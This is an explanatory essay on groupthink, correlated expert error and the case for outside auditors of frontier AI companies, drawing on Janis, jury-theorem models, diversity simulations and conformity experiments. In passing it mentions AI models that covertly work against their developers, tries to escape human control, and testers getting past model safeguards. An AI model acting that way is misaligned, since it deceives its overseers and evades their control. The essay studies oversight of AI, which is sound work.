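# Groupthink and shared error among experts, and the case for bringing outsiders into judgments of AI risk

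## What the argument for outsiders claims

Experts who work closely together can make the same mistakes. They have had similar training, read the same papers, use the same tools, and are paid by the same few employers and funders, and many are friends. Their agreement looks like strong evidence, but sometimes they are all repeating one mistake. The usual examples are NASA's launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, American intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, and the risk models that banks trusted before the 2008 financial crisis.

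A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and largely judge for themselves how dangerous those systems are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential material check the companies' safety claims. One reason it gives is that outsiders would guard against groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when a cohesive group's drive for agreement overrides its members' realistic appraisal of the alternatives.

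The full argument has five steps:

1. The members of a community are alike in their training, sources and incentives.
2. Their errors are therefore correlated: on a given question they tend to be wrong in the same direction.
3. The community's own review does not catch these errors.
4. Some outsiders make different errors, and know enough to help.
5. Someone with power over the decision acts on what the outsiders say.

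Steps one to three, if true, show that the experts share a weakness, but not that outsiders would do better or that anyone would listen to them.

Any of the five steps can fail while the others hold. A community that looks uniform may be full of people who disagree. Its members may be alike in ways that make no difference to the question at hand. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) expect differences of background to reduce correlated errors on complex and uncertain tasks, but to matter little on routine ones. Internal review sometimes works. The outsiders may have learned the subject from the insiders, or may know too little about it to notice anything new. And a company may ignore its auditors' findings and release the product. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, a figure chosen only for illustration,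 and the steps were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time.

The steps also call for different evidence. Mathematical models can work out how much correlated error reduces a group's accuracy (step two), but finding out how alike the members of a real community are takes surveys and scored forecasts. Experiments on conformity and inquiries after disasters both bear on whether a group corrects itself. The inquiries are useful because investigators can read the memos and question the witnesses. Evidence on step four comes from the record of outsiders, including those who misled people, and evidence on step five comes from what companies did after outside reviewers reported to them.

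### Janis's model of groupthink

Janis began with a question President Kennedy asked after the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961: "How could we have been so stupid?" In *Groupthink*, an early draft of an article he published in 1971, Janis rejected stupidity as the explanation, since Kennedy's advisers included some of the ablest people in American government. He went through hundreds of documents on that decision and three others: the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the escalation of the Korean War, and the escalation in Vietnam. He also studied two successes for contrast, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. He followed the article with a book in 1972 and a revised edition in 1982.

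The model starts with three kinds of conditions that produce groupthink, according to *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022), a critical review by a management scholar. First, the group has to be at least moderately cohesive, though cohesion alone is not enough. Second, faults in the group's structure make groupthink more likely. These are isolation, a leader who isn't impartial, no norm of methodical procedure, and members who share a social background and an ideology. Third, the members are under stress, either because they face a threat and see little hope of a better answer than their leader's, or because recent failures have shaken their confidence.

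Janis expected groups under these conditions to show eight symptoms. One is a feeling of invulnerability. When Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander at Pearl Harbor, heard that his intelligence staff had lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers, he joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, just outside Honolulu. Members also explain warnings away together, take their own side's morality for granted, and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. Kennedy's advisers, for example, believed that a few obsolete bombers could wipe out Castro's air force in one surprise attack.

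The remaining four symptoms concern dissent. Members put pressure on anyone who voices a doubt, as President Johnson did when he greeted one adviser as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Doubters censor themselves. Members take silence for consent, so they believe the group is unanimous when it isn't. Some members become what Janis called mindguards, who shield the leader from unwelcome information. President Kennedy's brother Robert took the historian Arthur Schlesinger aside at a party and told him to stop pressing his objections to the Bay of Pigs invasion. Schlesinger had put those objections in a memorandum, then kept nearly silent in the meetings. Janis thought that a group in this state considers too few options, never returns to the ones it dropped, ignores the experts in its own organisation and makes no plan for failure.

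Janis distinguished groupthink from fear of punishment. He argued that members of a cohesive group feel accepted and so worry less about punishment, but are more prone to groupthink because they have absorbed the group's norms and do not want to disturb its unity. An employee who keeps quiet to avoid dismissal is therefore a poor example of groupthink. The distinction is not clean, though, because Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink include direct pressure on doubters.

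The Bay of Pigs is an awkward case for the argument, because outsiders judged the plan better than the group did and the invasion still went ahead. Senator J. William Fulbright, who did not belong to the group, spoke against the plan at Kennedy's invitation. When he finished, the president moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Three officials outside the circle, Chester Bowles, Edward R. Murrow and Roger Hilsman, also had strong objections, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass them on.

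Janis still recommended bringing experts from outside the core group to each meeting and encouraging them to challenge its members. He also wanted several separate groups to work on the same question. Much of his other advice was about procedure, such as appointing a devil's advocate, having the leader hold back his own preference, and holding a "second-chance" meeting for leftover doubts. He took many of these practices from the missile crisis. Before the crisis, Kennedy had changed how his advisers deliberated, though they were mostly the same people. This is only one case, but it suggests that a group of insiders can do much better without changing its members.

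People now use the word "groupthink" more loosely than Janis's theory does. Aldag distinguishes four current meanings. The loosest covers any group process that comes before a bad outcome, which makes every fiasco groupthink by definition. Janis required practically all of the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defective decision-making, in a situation of severe stress. Even that stricter model has done badly in experiments.

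Few accusations of groupthink at AI companies would meet Janis's standard. In one of the blunter ones, *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport (2026) describes a "messianic" style of thinking in which the companies see themselves as humanity's only hope against superintelligent AI. If he is right, that is one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, belief in the group's own morality. Newport also argues from the companies' public statements, whereas Janis had accounts of what people said in the meetings he studied.

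### Shared error without a meeting

Experts' errors are correlated when they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same question, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. This can happen even among people who have never met and feel no pressure to conform. If ten strangers own thermometers from the same faulty batch, each of which reads two degrees high, their average reading will also be two degrees too high. Adding ten more owners of the same thermometer would not improve it.

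People inside the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and institutes concerned with severe risks from advanced AI) have worried about shared error in their own field. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *intellectual diversity in ai safety*, describes a field that hardly takes newcomers seriously until they have absorbed *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and some of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. The less varied the field's intellectual pedigree, the post continues, "the more likely it is that everyone is making correlated mistakes." A shared reading list can produce such mistakes even among people who never meet.

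The post also considers the objection that biologists share a reading list too, and that biology is better for it. Its answer is that AI safety is younger and has fewer testable facts to correct it, so a mistaken premise can survive for longer. That seems right, though the answer weakens as researchers get more real systems to experiment on. Commenters disputed the post's premise. One had started work on AI safety before reading the book, and disliked the approach of Yudkowsky's institute. Another thought that many active researchers, perhaps a majority, knew Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views but accepted only parts of them. Both sides are reporting impressions, and finding out whether the field is a monoculture (a community whose members rely on the same assumptions, methods, sources or tools) would require measurement.

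Groupthink and shared error need different remedies. A devil's advocate may help people who are suppressing their doubts, but does little for people who have no doubts because they all learned from the same source. They need someone with different information. Across organisations, either problem can also occur without the other. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that the developers of several AI content filters may each ignore dissenting views, yet the filters may make quite different mistakes if each team listened to a different majority. Similarly, five companies might each suffer from groupthink but err in different directions, and then comparing them would expose many of their errors. Or their staff might argue freely and still share a blind spot because all five companies rely on the same safety tests.

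### Not knowing and not acting

When an organisation fails to avoid a disaster, either nobody inside knew of the danger, or somebody knew and was ignored. The two cases look much the same from outside. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction when they explain why AI companies' internal evaluations fall short. Developers have a limited ability to foresee the risks of what they build, and they also have commercial reasons to judge their precautions sufficient. Those reasons can lead to pressure on a safety team to narrow its work or approve a release early.

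An outsider can remedy insiders' ignorance only by bringing knowledge they lack, which is a high bar in a technical field. If the problem is inaction, the outsider may not need superior knowledge. It can be enough to listen to insiders who voice disagreement and have the standing to make executives answer. Some of the remedy also lies inside the organisation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a safety culture as one that makes it legitimate for individuals to report risks, question assumptions and refuse to proceed.

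How much dissenters can tell outsiders depends heavily on their employer. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, describe a dispute at OpenAI. Its president signed a White House accord under which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Two days later, the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. They deny this and say they dealt with external parties only as their jobs allowed. One says he was told he had lost the company's trust by speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The article is an opinion piece by people who campaign for whistleblowers, the facts are disputed, and it does not show that OpenAI ignored a particular warning. But on either account,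 the company decides what its staff may tell an evaluator, so an outsider who is useful mainly for hearing dissenters can quickly stop being useful.

### The insiders and the kinds of outsider

The AI insiders are a fairly small world. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are at the centre, with safety teams that test models and study how they fail. Separate organisations also evaluate the models. METR measures what AI systems can do when they act on their own, and investigates incidents together with developers. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators. Much of the money comes from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces how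 staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. The chief executive of one evaluator, Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy, run a grant-making programme on AI and co-founded a forecasting institute. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), also found close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation.

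Whether an evaluator is an outsider therefore depends on whose error is in question. METR is an outsider when one company is too optimistic about its own product, but if the whole AI safety community shares a false assumption, METR may well share it too. Bak-Coleman argues that ties of money and friendship would lead a reasonable observer to trust evaluations less, as most people would trust the oil industry's inspectors less if oil companies' investors funded them. He does not show that these ties have biased any particular evaluation, and he grants that a few of the Forum's members do not fit the pattern.

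Experts from another organisation offer the most technical competence and perhaps the least independence of mind. They also have limits that no funding rule would remove. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict on that question is therefore another expert judgment, so she wants the underlying evidence published. University researchers are a partial alternative. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), academics described a sceptical culture, formed by peer review and decades of broken promises about AI, while company staff described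 commercial incentives and first-hand experience of fast progress. The two groups probably err in different directions, which is useful even if the academics are no more accurate. But Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the companies are hiring away the professors and students whom society would need to govern AI.

An expert from another discipline brings methods the insiders never learned. Accident investigators know how organisations find reasons to dismiss warnings, and a clinical psychologist may foresee how a vulnerable user will respond to a chatbot's advice. Such people need time and help to understand the technology, and some never understand it well enough. Officials and journalists usually know even less about it. They are most useful when an insider already knows about a problem, because an official may be able to force an organisation to hand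 over documents and a journalist can publish them.

Members of the public know their own circumstances. White and Asian, English-speaking men dominate AI research, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which cites concerns that the field will neglect problems in India and other non-Western countries. Fazelpour and Fleisher caution that belonging to an affected group does not by itself confer insight, which they think comes from shared critical reflection on the group's situation. Belonging to such a group also would not tell anyone whether a model's training has gone wrong. But technical experts have no special authority on how much risk is worth running.

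None of these people can help unless someone acts on what they report. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies. They ask for independence, a range of viewpoints, openness about methods and findings, protection from retaliation, and the same access as a senior employee. Nothing on the list obliges a company to change its plans when a finding is bad. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched for public signs that companies had responded to 179 significant risks identified by outside evaluators. For 154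 of the risks, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented and attributed to the finding. Some companies may have responded without saying so publicly, which the search would have missed.

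## What mathematical models say about correlated error

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved his jury theorem, which concerns a group voting on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer. The theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above a half, and that the votes are statistically independent, so learning that one member is right gives no information about whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101.

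Most of that improvement comes from independence, which real groups rarely have. Even a secret ballot does not guarantee independence, because voters still share what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls common causes, such as evidence or methods.

*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) proves a version of the theorem that allows for common causes. In its model, problems are either easy or hard. On an easy problem, each person is right with probability p, which is more than a half. On a hard problem, each is right with probability 1 − p, because the evidence they all see is misleading. In one example, a team of doctors has to judge whether a woman is pregnant after her test has given a rare false negative. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy.

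Suppose that 80% of problems are easy, and that each person is right 60% of the time on easy problems and 40% of the time on hard ones. One person is then right 56% of the time overall, and the majority of a very large group is right 80% of the time. The group is well worth having, but adding more people can't bring its error rate below 20%. The size of the majority doesn't show which answers are wrong, because the votes split about 60 to 40 on easy and hard problems alike.

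Correlated errors can also make unanimity misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one in 66. The paper is about AI models, whose errors are also correlated, but the same arithmetic applies to people.

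In one classic model of dependence between voters, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Surprisingly little copying can remove a large group's advantage in accuracy. If each voter is right 60% of the time when voting independently, and copies the leader more than one time in six, then a very large group is wrong whenever the leader is wrong, so thousands of voters are no more accurate than the leader alone.

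Other models have no leader. Krishna Ladha (1992) described dependence by the correlation between each pair of voters, and later theorems by Ladha and others show that majorities do better as voters become more independent. Pairwise correlations are convenient, but they don't determine how often the majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024) gives an extreme example in which a randomly chosen bare majority is right on each question. In a group of 101, exactly 51 people are right each time. If exactly 50 were right each time instead, the pairwise correlations would be identical and the members almost equally accurate, but the majority would always be wrong.

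### How many judges a group is worth

Many judgments about risk are numbers, such as a probability or a date, and for these the cost of correlation is easy to work out. Let n judges estimate the same quantity. Over many questions each judge's error averages zero and has variance s² (the average squared error), and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is the n separate variances plus a covariance of rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

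variance = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m fully independent judges would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges, meaning how many fully independent judges would be as accurate as the group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of a hundred insiders each have variance s² and any two have a correlation of 0.3, the average of their judgments has a variance of 0.307s². An average of about 3.3 independent judges with the same individual variance would be equally precise.

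Each insider's error can be split into a shared part, with variance 0.3s², and a private part, with variance 0.7s². Averaging a hundred insiders reduces the private variance to 0.007s² but leaves the shared variance unchanged. Adding a hundred more of the same kind halves the remaining private variance, which lowers the total from 0.307s² to 0.3035s², or about 1%. However many join, their average is never more accurate than that of 1/r independent judges, which here is 3.33.

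Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated upper bounds on the precision and value of information from sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution, and described these bounds as "remarkably low". Even a weak correlation has a large effect in a big group. *Odds Law* (2026) gives an example in which the vote share of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1 is about as steady as that of ten independent voters.

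The formula describes errors that average to zero over many questions. If the insiders are also too optimistic on every question, that bias adds to the error the formula gives.

### What one outsider adds

Now let one outsider join the hundred insiders. This might be an expert from another discipline, whose errors have nothing to do with theirs but who knows the technology less well, so that the variance is 2s², twice that of an insider. If the outsider's estimate gets weight w and the insiders' average gets the rest, the combined variance is

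0.307s²(1 − w)² + 2s²w²

The variance is smallest, at 0.266s², when w is about 0.13. That is 13% lower than the insiders managed alone, and more than ten times the improvement from the hundred extra insiders. But the gain depends heavily on the weight. Above about 0.27, including the outsider makes the estimate worse than leaving them out. If a chairman gives the outsider's estimate the same weight as the insiders' average, the variance is 88% higher than with the insiders alone. If the outsider instead counts the same as each of the 100 insiders, it falls by less than 2%.

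Nobody who runs such a group knows the right weight in advance. In principle, they could estimate it from the judges' past records. But estimating skill and correlation from a short record introduces errors, as *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* points out, and cruder methods that assume equal skill or independence often do better in practice. Judgments about severe AI risk have a very short record. Equal weights would be the cautious choice, but they would lose most of the benefit of including this outsider.

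How much an outsider helps also depends on competence. An uncorrelated outsider who is as accurate as an insider would cut the variance by about 23% if given the best weight. One with ten times an insider's variance would cut it by at most 3%, and would increase it at any weight above 6%.

The calculation is even more sensitive to the assumption that the outsider's errors are uncorrelated with the insiders'. If the original outsider's error instead has a correlation of 0.1 with each insider's, the best possible improvement drops from 13% to about 4%. At a correlation of about 0.22, it vanishes. That is still lower than the insiders' correlation with each other, so an outsider who is less accurate than the insiders can add nothing despite being more independent. This could easily happen with an outsider who learned the subject from the insiders' own papers.

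Several outsiders can help much more than one if they differ from each other. Ten of the original outsiders, uncorrelated with the insiders and with each other, would cut the variance by 61% at the best weights. If the ten came from one profession and their errors had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the cut would be 29%. It would therefore make sense to recruit from several backgrounds before hiring a second person from any one of them.

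More general models support this. The psychologist Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that a new expert is more valuable if they lower the average correlation in the group, so picking the most accurate individuals one by one does not give the best team. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) found that the ideal crowd has negatively correlated errors, meaning that some members tend to guess too high when others guess too low. It gives a formula for when a less skilled but different judge is the better recruit. It also found that combining judgments is almost always better than relying on the member who seems best, unless there is a sure way to identify the best member. This result only compares the crowd with individuals, and a crowd that beats most of its members can still be badly wrong.

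All of these calculations treat the outsider as one more estimate to average in, but outsiders can also point out facts that insiders have missed. Suppose an accident investigator found a flaw in a test that every insider relied on, and they all corrected for it. Their shared error would shrink. If the shared part of their variance halved, their total variance would fall by 49%, from 0.307s² to 0.157s², without the investigator estimating anything. An outsider may therefore help far more by supplying a checkable fact than by giving an opinion, and nobody has to decide how much weight the outsider deserves in order to use the fact.

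### Page's identity

The social scientist Scott Page popularised a simple equation about groups that estimate a number:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error equals average individual error minus diversity. Crowd error is the squared difference between the group's average estimate and the truth, average individual error is the mean of the members' own squared errors, and diversity is the mean squared distance of their estimates from the group's average. The equation is true of any set of numbers. Adding a member usually changes both average individual error and diversity, so it is misleading to quote the equation, as people sometimes do, as proof that diversity makes groups more accurate.

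For example, suppose three engineers estimate that a part will last 14, 15 and 16 months, and the true answer is 10. Their average is 15, so the crowd error is 25. The average individual error is 25.67 and the diversity is only 0.67.

| Group | Average estimate | Average individual error | Diversity | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three engineers | 15 | 25.67 | 0.67 | 25 |
| With an outsider who says 5 | 12.5 | 25.5 | 19.25 | 6.25 |
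| With an outsider who says 35 | 20 | 175.5 | 75.5 | 100 |

An outsider who estimates 5 is as wrong as the middle engineer, but in the opposite direction, and cuts the crowd error by three quarters. An outsider who estimates 35 adds far more diversity but quadruples the crowd error. Before the part fails, nobody can tell from the estimates alone whether an outsider has reduced the crowd error or increased it.

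### Whether diversity can beat ability

Members of a group can build on each other's work as well as average their judgments. In *Making the Difference*, Scott Page claims that diversity helps more when they build on each other's work than when they average, because tools can achieve more in combination than separately. The best-known argument for this is in Lu Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They compared a team of the best individual performers with a team picked at random from the same population of intelligent problem solvers, and the random team did better.

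In their simulation, a problem is a ring of 2,000 locations, each with a random score, and solvers try to find a high one. Each solver has a short list of step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 12. Solvers check the locations that many steps ahead, move whenever they find a higher score, and stop when none of their steps leads to an improvement. In a team, the next member takes over from that spot, and the team stops only when everyone is stuck. The best individual performers tend to have similar lists, so they get stuck in the same places. A random team has more varied lists and usually keeps going longer.

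Hong and Page also proved that, given an enormous pool of solvers, a large enough random team will almost certainly outperform a team of the top-ranked solvers. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that for any solution short of the best, some solver in the population can improve on it, and that one type of solver is better on average than every other. With a pool that large, the top-ranked team will consist of copies of the single best type and will get stuck wherever that type does. The random team will almost certainly include someone who can improve on any given solution short of the best, so it will keep improving until it finds the best one.

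In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called the arguments in Hong and Page's paper "fundamentally flawed". She objected that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, because if somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution, a team that includes everybody will obviously find the best one. She also argued that the random team's success in the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, not diversity. Romaniega (2023) extended the criticism to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who had used the theorem to argue that large groups of citizens can make better decisions than a few experts. He argues that Landemore misstates the theorem's hypotheses. One reason to doubt such uses is that Hong and Page drew their random team from a pool of capable solvers, and a random sample of the public would not all be capable of solving a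 technical problem.

The philosopher Daniel Singer replied to Thompson in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's result, and that randomness was only a way to get diversity. Singer and Garzino Demo still rely on Hong and Page's result for hard problems in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, a 2026 paper that recommends building varied teams of AI systems. In other simulations, the random team's advantage depends on how sharply scores vary between neighbouring locations. If neighbouring scores are similar, as they would be in many real problems, the team of top performers wins under otherwise similar conditions. The diverse team can regain the advantage when a wider range of methods is available. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the original models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that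 these models give no reliable evidence of when.

Thompson seems to be right about the theorem, but the mechanism is still plausible. People with the same training get stuck in the same places, and it can take a different method to move them on. How far this carries over to AI depends on the task. In Hong and Page's model everyone can see the score, so the team adopts an improvement as soon as somebody finds one. Searching for flaws in an AI system is somewhat like that, since a tester who gets past a model's safeguards can show the company how it was done. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe is very different because there is no visible score, so a group that hears a better estimate may not recognise it.

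### Communities that settle too early

The formulas above treat the correlation as fixed, but in a real community it changes as people talk. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in papers of 2007 and 2010. The model can describe doctors choosing between an established treatment and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever treatment currently looks better, sees how their patients do, and shares the results with the colleagues they are in touch with. Everyone updates their beliefs correctly on the evidence they receive.

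If every doctor hears from every other, the group agrees quickly, but an unlucky run of early results can persuade all of them to drop the new treatment at once. Nobody then gathers new evidence about it, so the mistake is permanent. If each doctor hears only from a couple of neighbours, those results spread more slowly, and somebody is likely to keep using the new treatment long enough to find out that it works. Sparsely connected groups therefore take longer to agree but are more often right. Stubborn doctors can have the same effect, though if they are too stubborn the group never agrees.

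The doctors in this model can go wrong because they are too well informed about each other's results, not because they feel pressure to conform or suppress doubts. The effect matters mainly for difficult questions. If the new treatment were much better, or each round produced a lot of data, even a closely connected group would rarely go wrong.

Singer and Garzino Demo illustrate the danger with research on stomach ulcers. Doctors had two hypotheses about the cause, excess acid and bacterial infection. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on that hypothesis nearly disappeared. A few people kept studying it, and by 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had evidence for infection, the correct hypothesis. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest that a more uniform community might have lost the idea. They may be right, but a single case cannot show what would have happened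 otherwise, and dissenters also keep many wrong hypotheses alive.

In this model, a community gains from members who keep testing ideas the others have given up on. These members need not be better informed than the others, and for a while it helps if they know less. This would favour funding separate research groups over adding outsiders to the insiders' meetings, where the outsiders would soon hear the same results as everyone else.

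### The number no model supplies

All the calculations about the hundred insiders used r = 0.3, which was chosen for illustration, and other values change the conclusion considerably. The table varies r but keeps the same outsider, who is uncorrelated with the insiders, has twice their variance, and receives the best weight each time.

| Correlation among 100 insiders | Effective number of judges | Cut in variance from 100 more insiders | Cut in variance from one outsider |
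|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 16.8 | 8% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 4% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 1% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.3% | 23% |

With a correlation of 0.05, a hundred more insiders would improve the estimate more than the outsider would. At 0.1 the outsider would improve it slightly more, and at 0.6 much more. The case for outsiders therefore depends on the size of the correlation, which has to be estimated from observation. Banks that pooled mortgages before 2008 faced a similar problem, because the safety of the pool depended on how strongly defaults were correlated.

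The formula for the effective number of judges needs the correlation between experts' errors, which is harder to measure than it seems. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects figures from earlier studies: 0.60 among managers and sales staff forecasting *Time* magazine's advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures describe how closely experts' judgments agree, so putting them straight into the formula would be wrong. Two excellent forecasters will agree closely because both are nearly right, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

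Low agreement doesn't prove useful independence either. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree more if the pieces of information available to them are correlated with each other and if they give those pieces similar weights, and less if they are careless. An outsider whose judgments hardly correlate with the insiders' may have a fresh perspective or may just be guessing.

Telling these possibilities apart requires comparing different judges' errors on many questions with known answers. The results apply only to similar questions, because a community might make varied mistakes about next year's AI test scores but share a single mistake about whether a safety method will work. Forecasts of test scores or company revenues can be scored within a year or two. There is nothing to score for a catastrophe that has never happened, so any estimate of the correlation has to come from easier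 questions.

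## What experiments show about conformity and dissent

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in a real disaster. A researcher can form some groups from friends and others from strangers, tell some leaders to push their own view, give one member a fact the others lack, and then compare the groups' decisions. Psychologists have tested Janis's model this way since the 1970s. Their results support his warnings about domineering leaders and, less firmly, about poor procedure. They give little support to his belief that the root cause of groupthink is cohesion, the members' attachment to the group and to each other.

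### Friends, strangers and leaders

In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink. In one of the earliest, from 1977, Flowers put undergraduates into groups of four, made up of either friends or strangers. Some leaders were trained to encourage discussion and others to press for their own solution. The groups played school administrators who faced money troubles, a possible strike and a teacher who could no longer keep order. Each member held some facts that the others lacked, so Flowers could count how many were shared. Groups with directive leaders shared fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions, but friendship made no difference.

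Leana used a similar design in 1985. Some groups were made up of strangers and others of students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks. Each group had 20 minutes to decide which employees a company should lay off. Directive leaders again narrowed the discussion, and their groups tended to accept the solution the leader had announced early on. But the strangers held back more information than the classmates, the opposite of what Janis's model predicts. Members with directive leaders also agreed less with the decision in private. They seem to have gone along with the leader, whereas Janis thought that victims of groupthink came to believe in the group's choice.

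The best laboratory evidence for Janis's theory comes from Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*. They suspected that earlier experiments had failed because the groups weren't under any real threat and didn't see themselves as groups. In their first experiment, 180 undergraduates worked in threes on a case about an assembly line where work was piling up at an ageing worker's station. To create cohesion, the experimenters gave some groups a group name to wear and five minutes to list what the members had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, they pointed a video camera at some groups and told them that recordings of badly functioning groups would be shown in training courses. Two coders scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers, which the case ruled out, scored 1, and rotating the workers every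 hour scored 7.

| Average quality of solution | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Less cohesive groups | 2.32 | 3.87 |
| More cohesive groups | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups made poor decisions under threat, as Janis would have expected, but groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly. Groups with only one of the two conditions made better decisions. The interaction between cohesion and threat explained about 14% of the variation in decision quality, a sizeable effect for this kind of study. The symptoms of groupthink didn't follow the same pattern. For example, members of cohesive groups said they felt more comfortable raising objections.

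A further experiment with 123 students partly replicated the result. This time all of the groups were cohesive. Those under threat scored 2.17 on average, and those under no threat scored 3.66. A third set of groups faced the same threat while music played. The experimenters told them that the music would probably harm their performance, although it had no effect in a pretest. These groups scored 3.68, apparently because they had an excuse if they failed. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is an attempt to protect the group's image. They suggested that outside experts and devil's advocates might make groupthink worse if members see them as a threat to that image. They did not test this, but if it is true, it is a reason to present an outside review as routine.

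Esser cites a meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues (1994) of nine laboratory studies, which found no overall relationship between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions. There was tentative evidence that cohesion did harm in large groups whose members were held together by liking each other rather than by commitment to the task, which is relevant to a community of friends.

The results on leadership are more consistent. In *Testing the groupthink model*, a later experiment, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Groups of people who tended to conform were no more prone to groupthink than other groups. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, had already warned that the leadership finding is partly true by definition. If a leader discourages discussion of alternatives, the group will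 naturally discuss fewer of them. It is harder to show that the group then makes a worse decision, and the early experiments on leadership mostly did not show this.

Isolation from outsiders is the part of Janis's model most relevant to the case for bringing them in, but it has hardly been tested. Esser found one laboratory study of it, by Moorhead and Montanari in 1986. The more isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt less invulnerable and consulted experts more.

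### Testing the model on historical decisions

In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues tested the model on ten real decisions, including seven that Janis had analysed himself. They described how each group had worked by sorting a standard set of statements according to how well they fitted historians' accounts. They then compared each description with ideal cases of groupthink and careful deliberation. The results matched Janis's classifications of all seven of his cases. President Carter's failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran, which Janis had suspected was groupthink, did not fit the pattern.

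Tetlock and colleagues also estimated that faults of structure and procedure, such as isolation and a biased leader, strongly predicted the drive for agreement, while cohesion and stress predicted it only weakly. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), which built on a study of 19 Cold War crises, also lists biased leadership and a lack of methodical procedure among the main causes of errors in handling information.

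The archival and laboratory findings agree, which is encouraging, but the historians knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know an outcome was bad infer that the process behind it was bad too, so a historian may describe a failed group as more closed-minded than it was. The laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the people coding a solution don't know its historical outcome.

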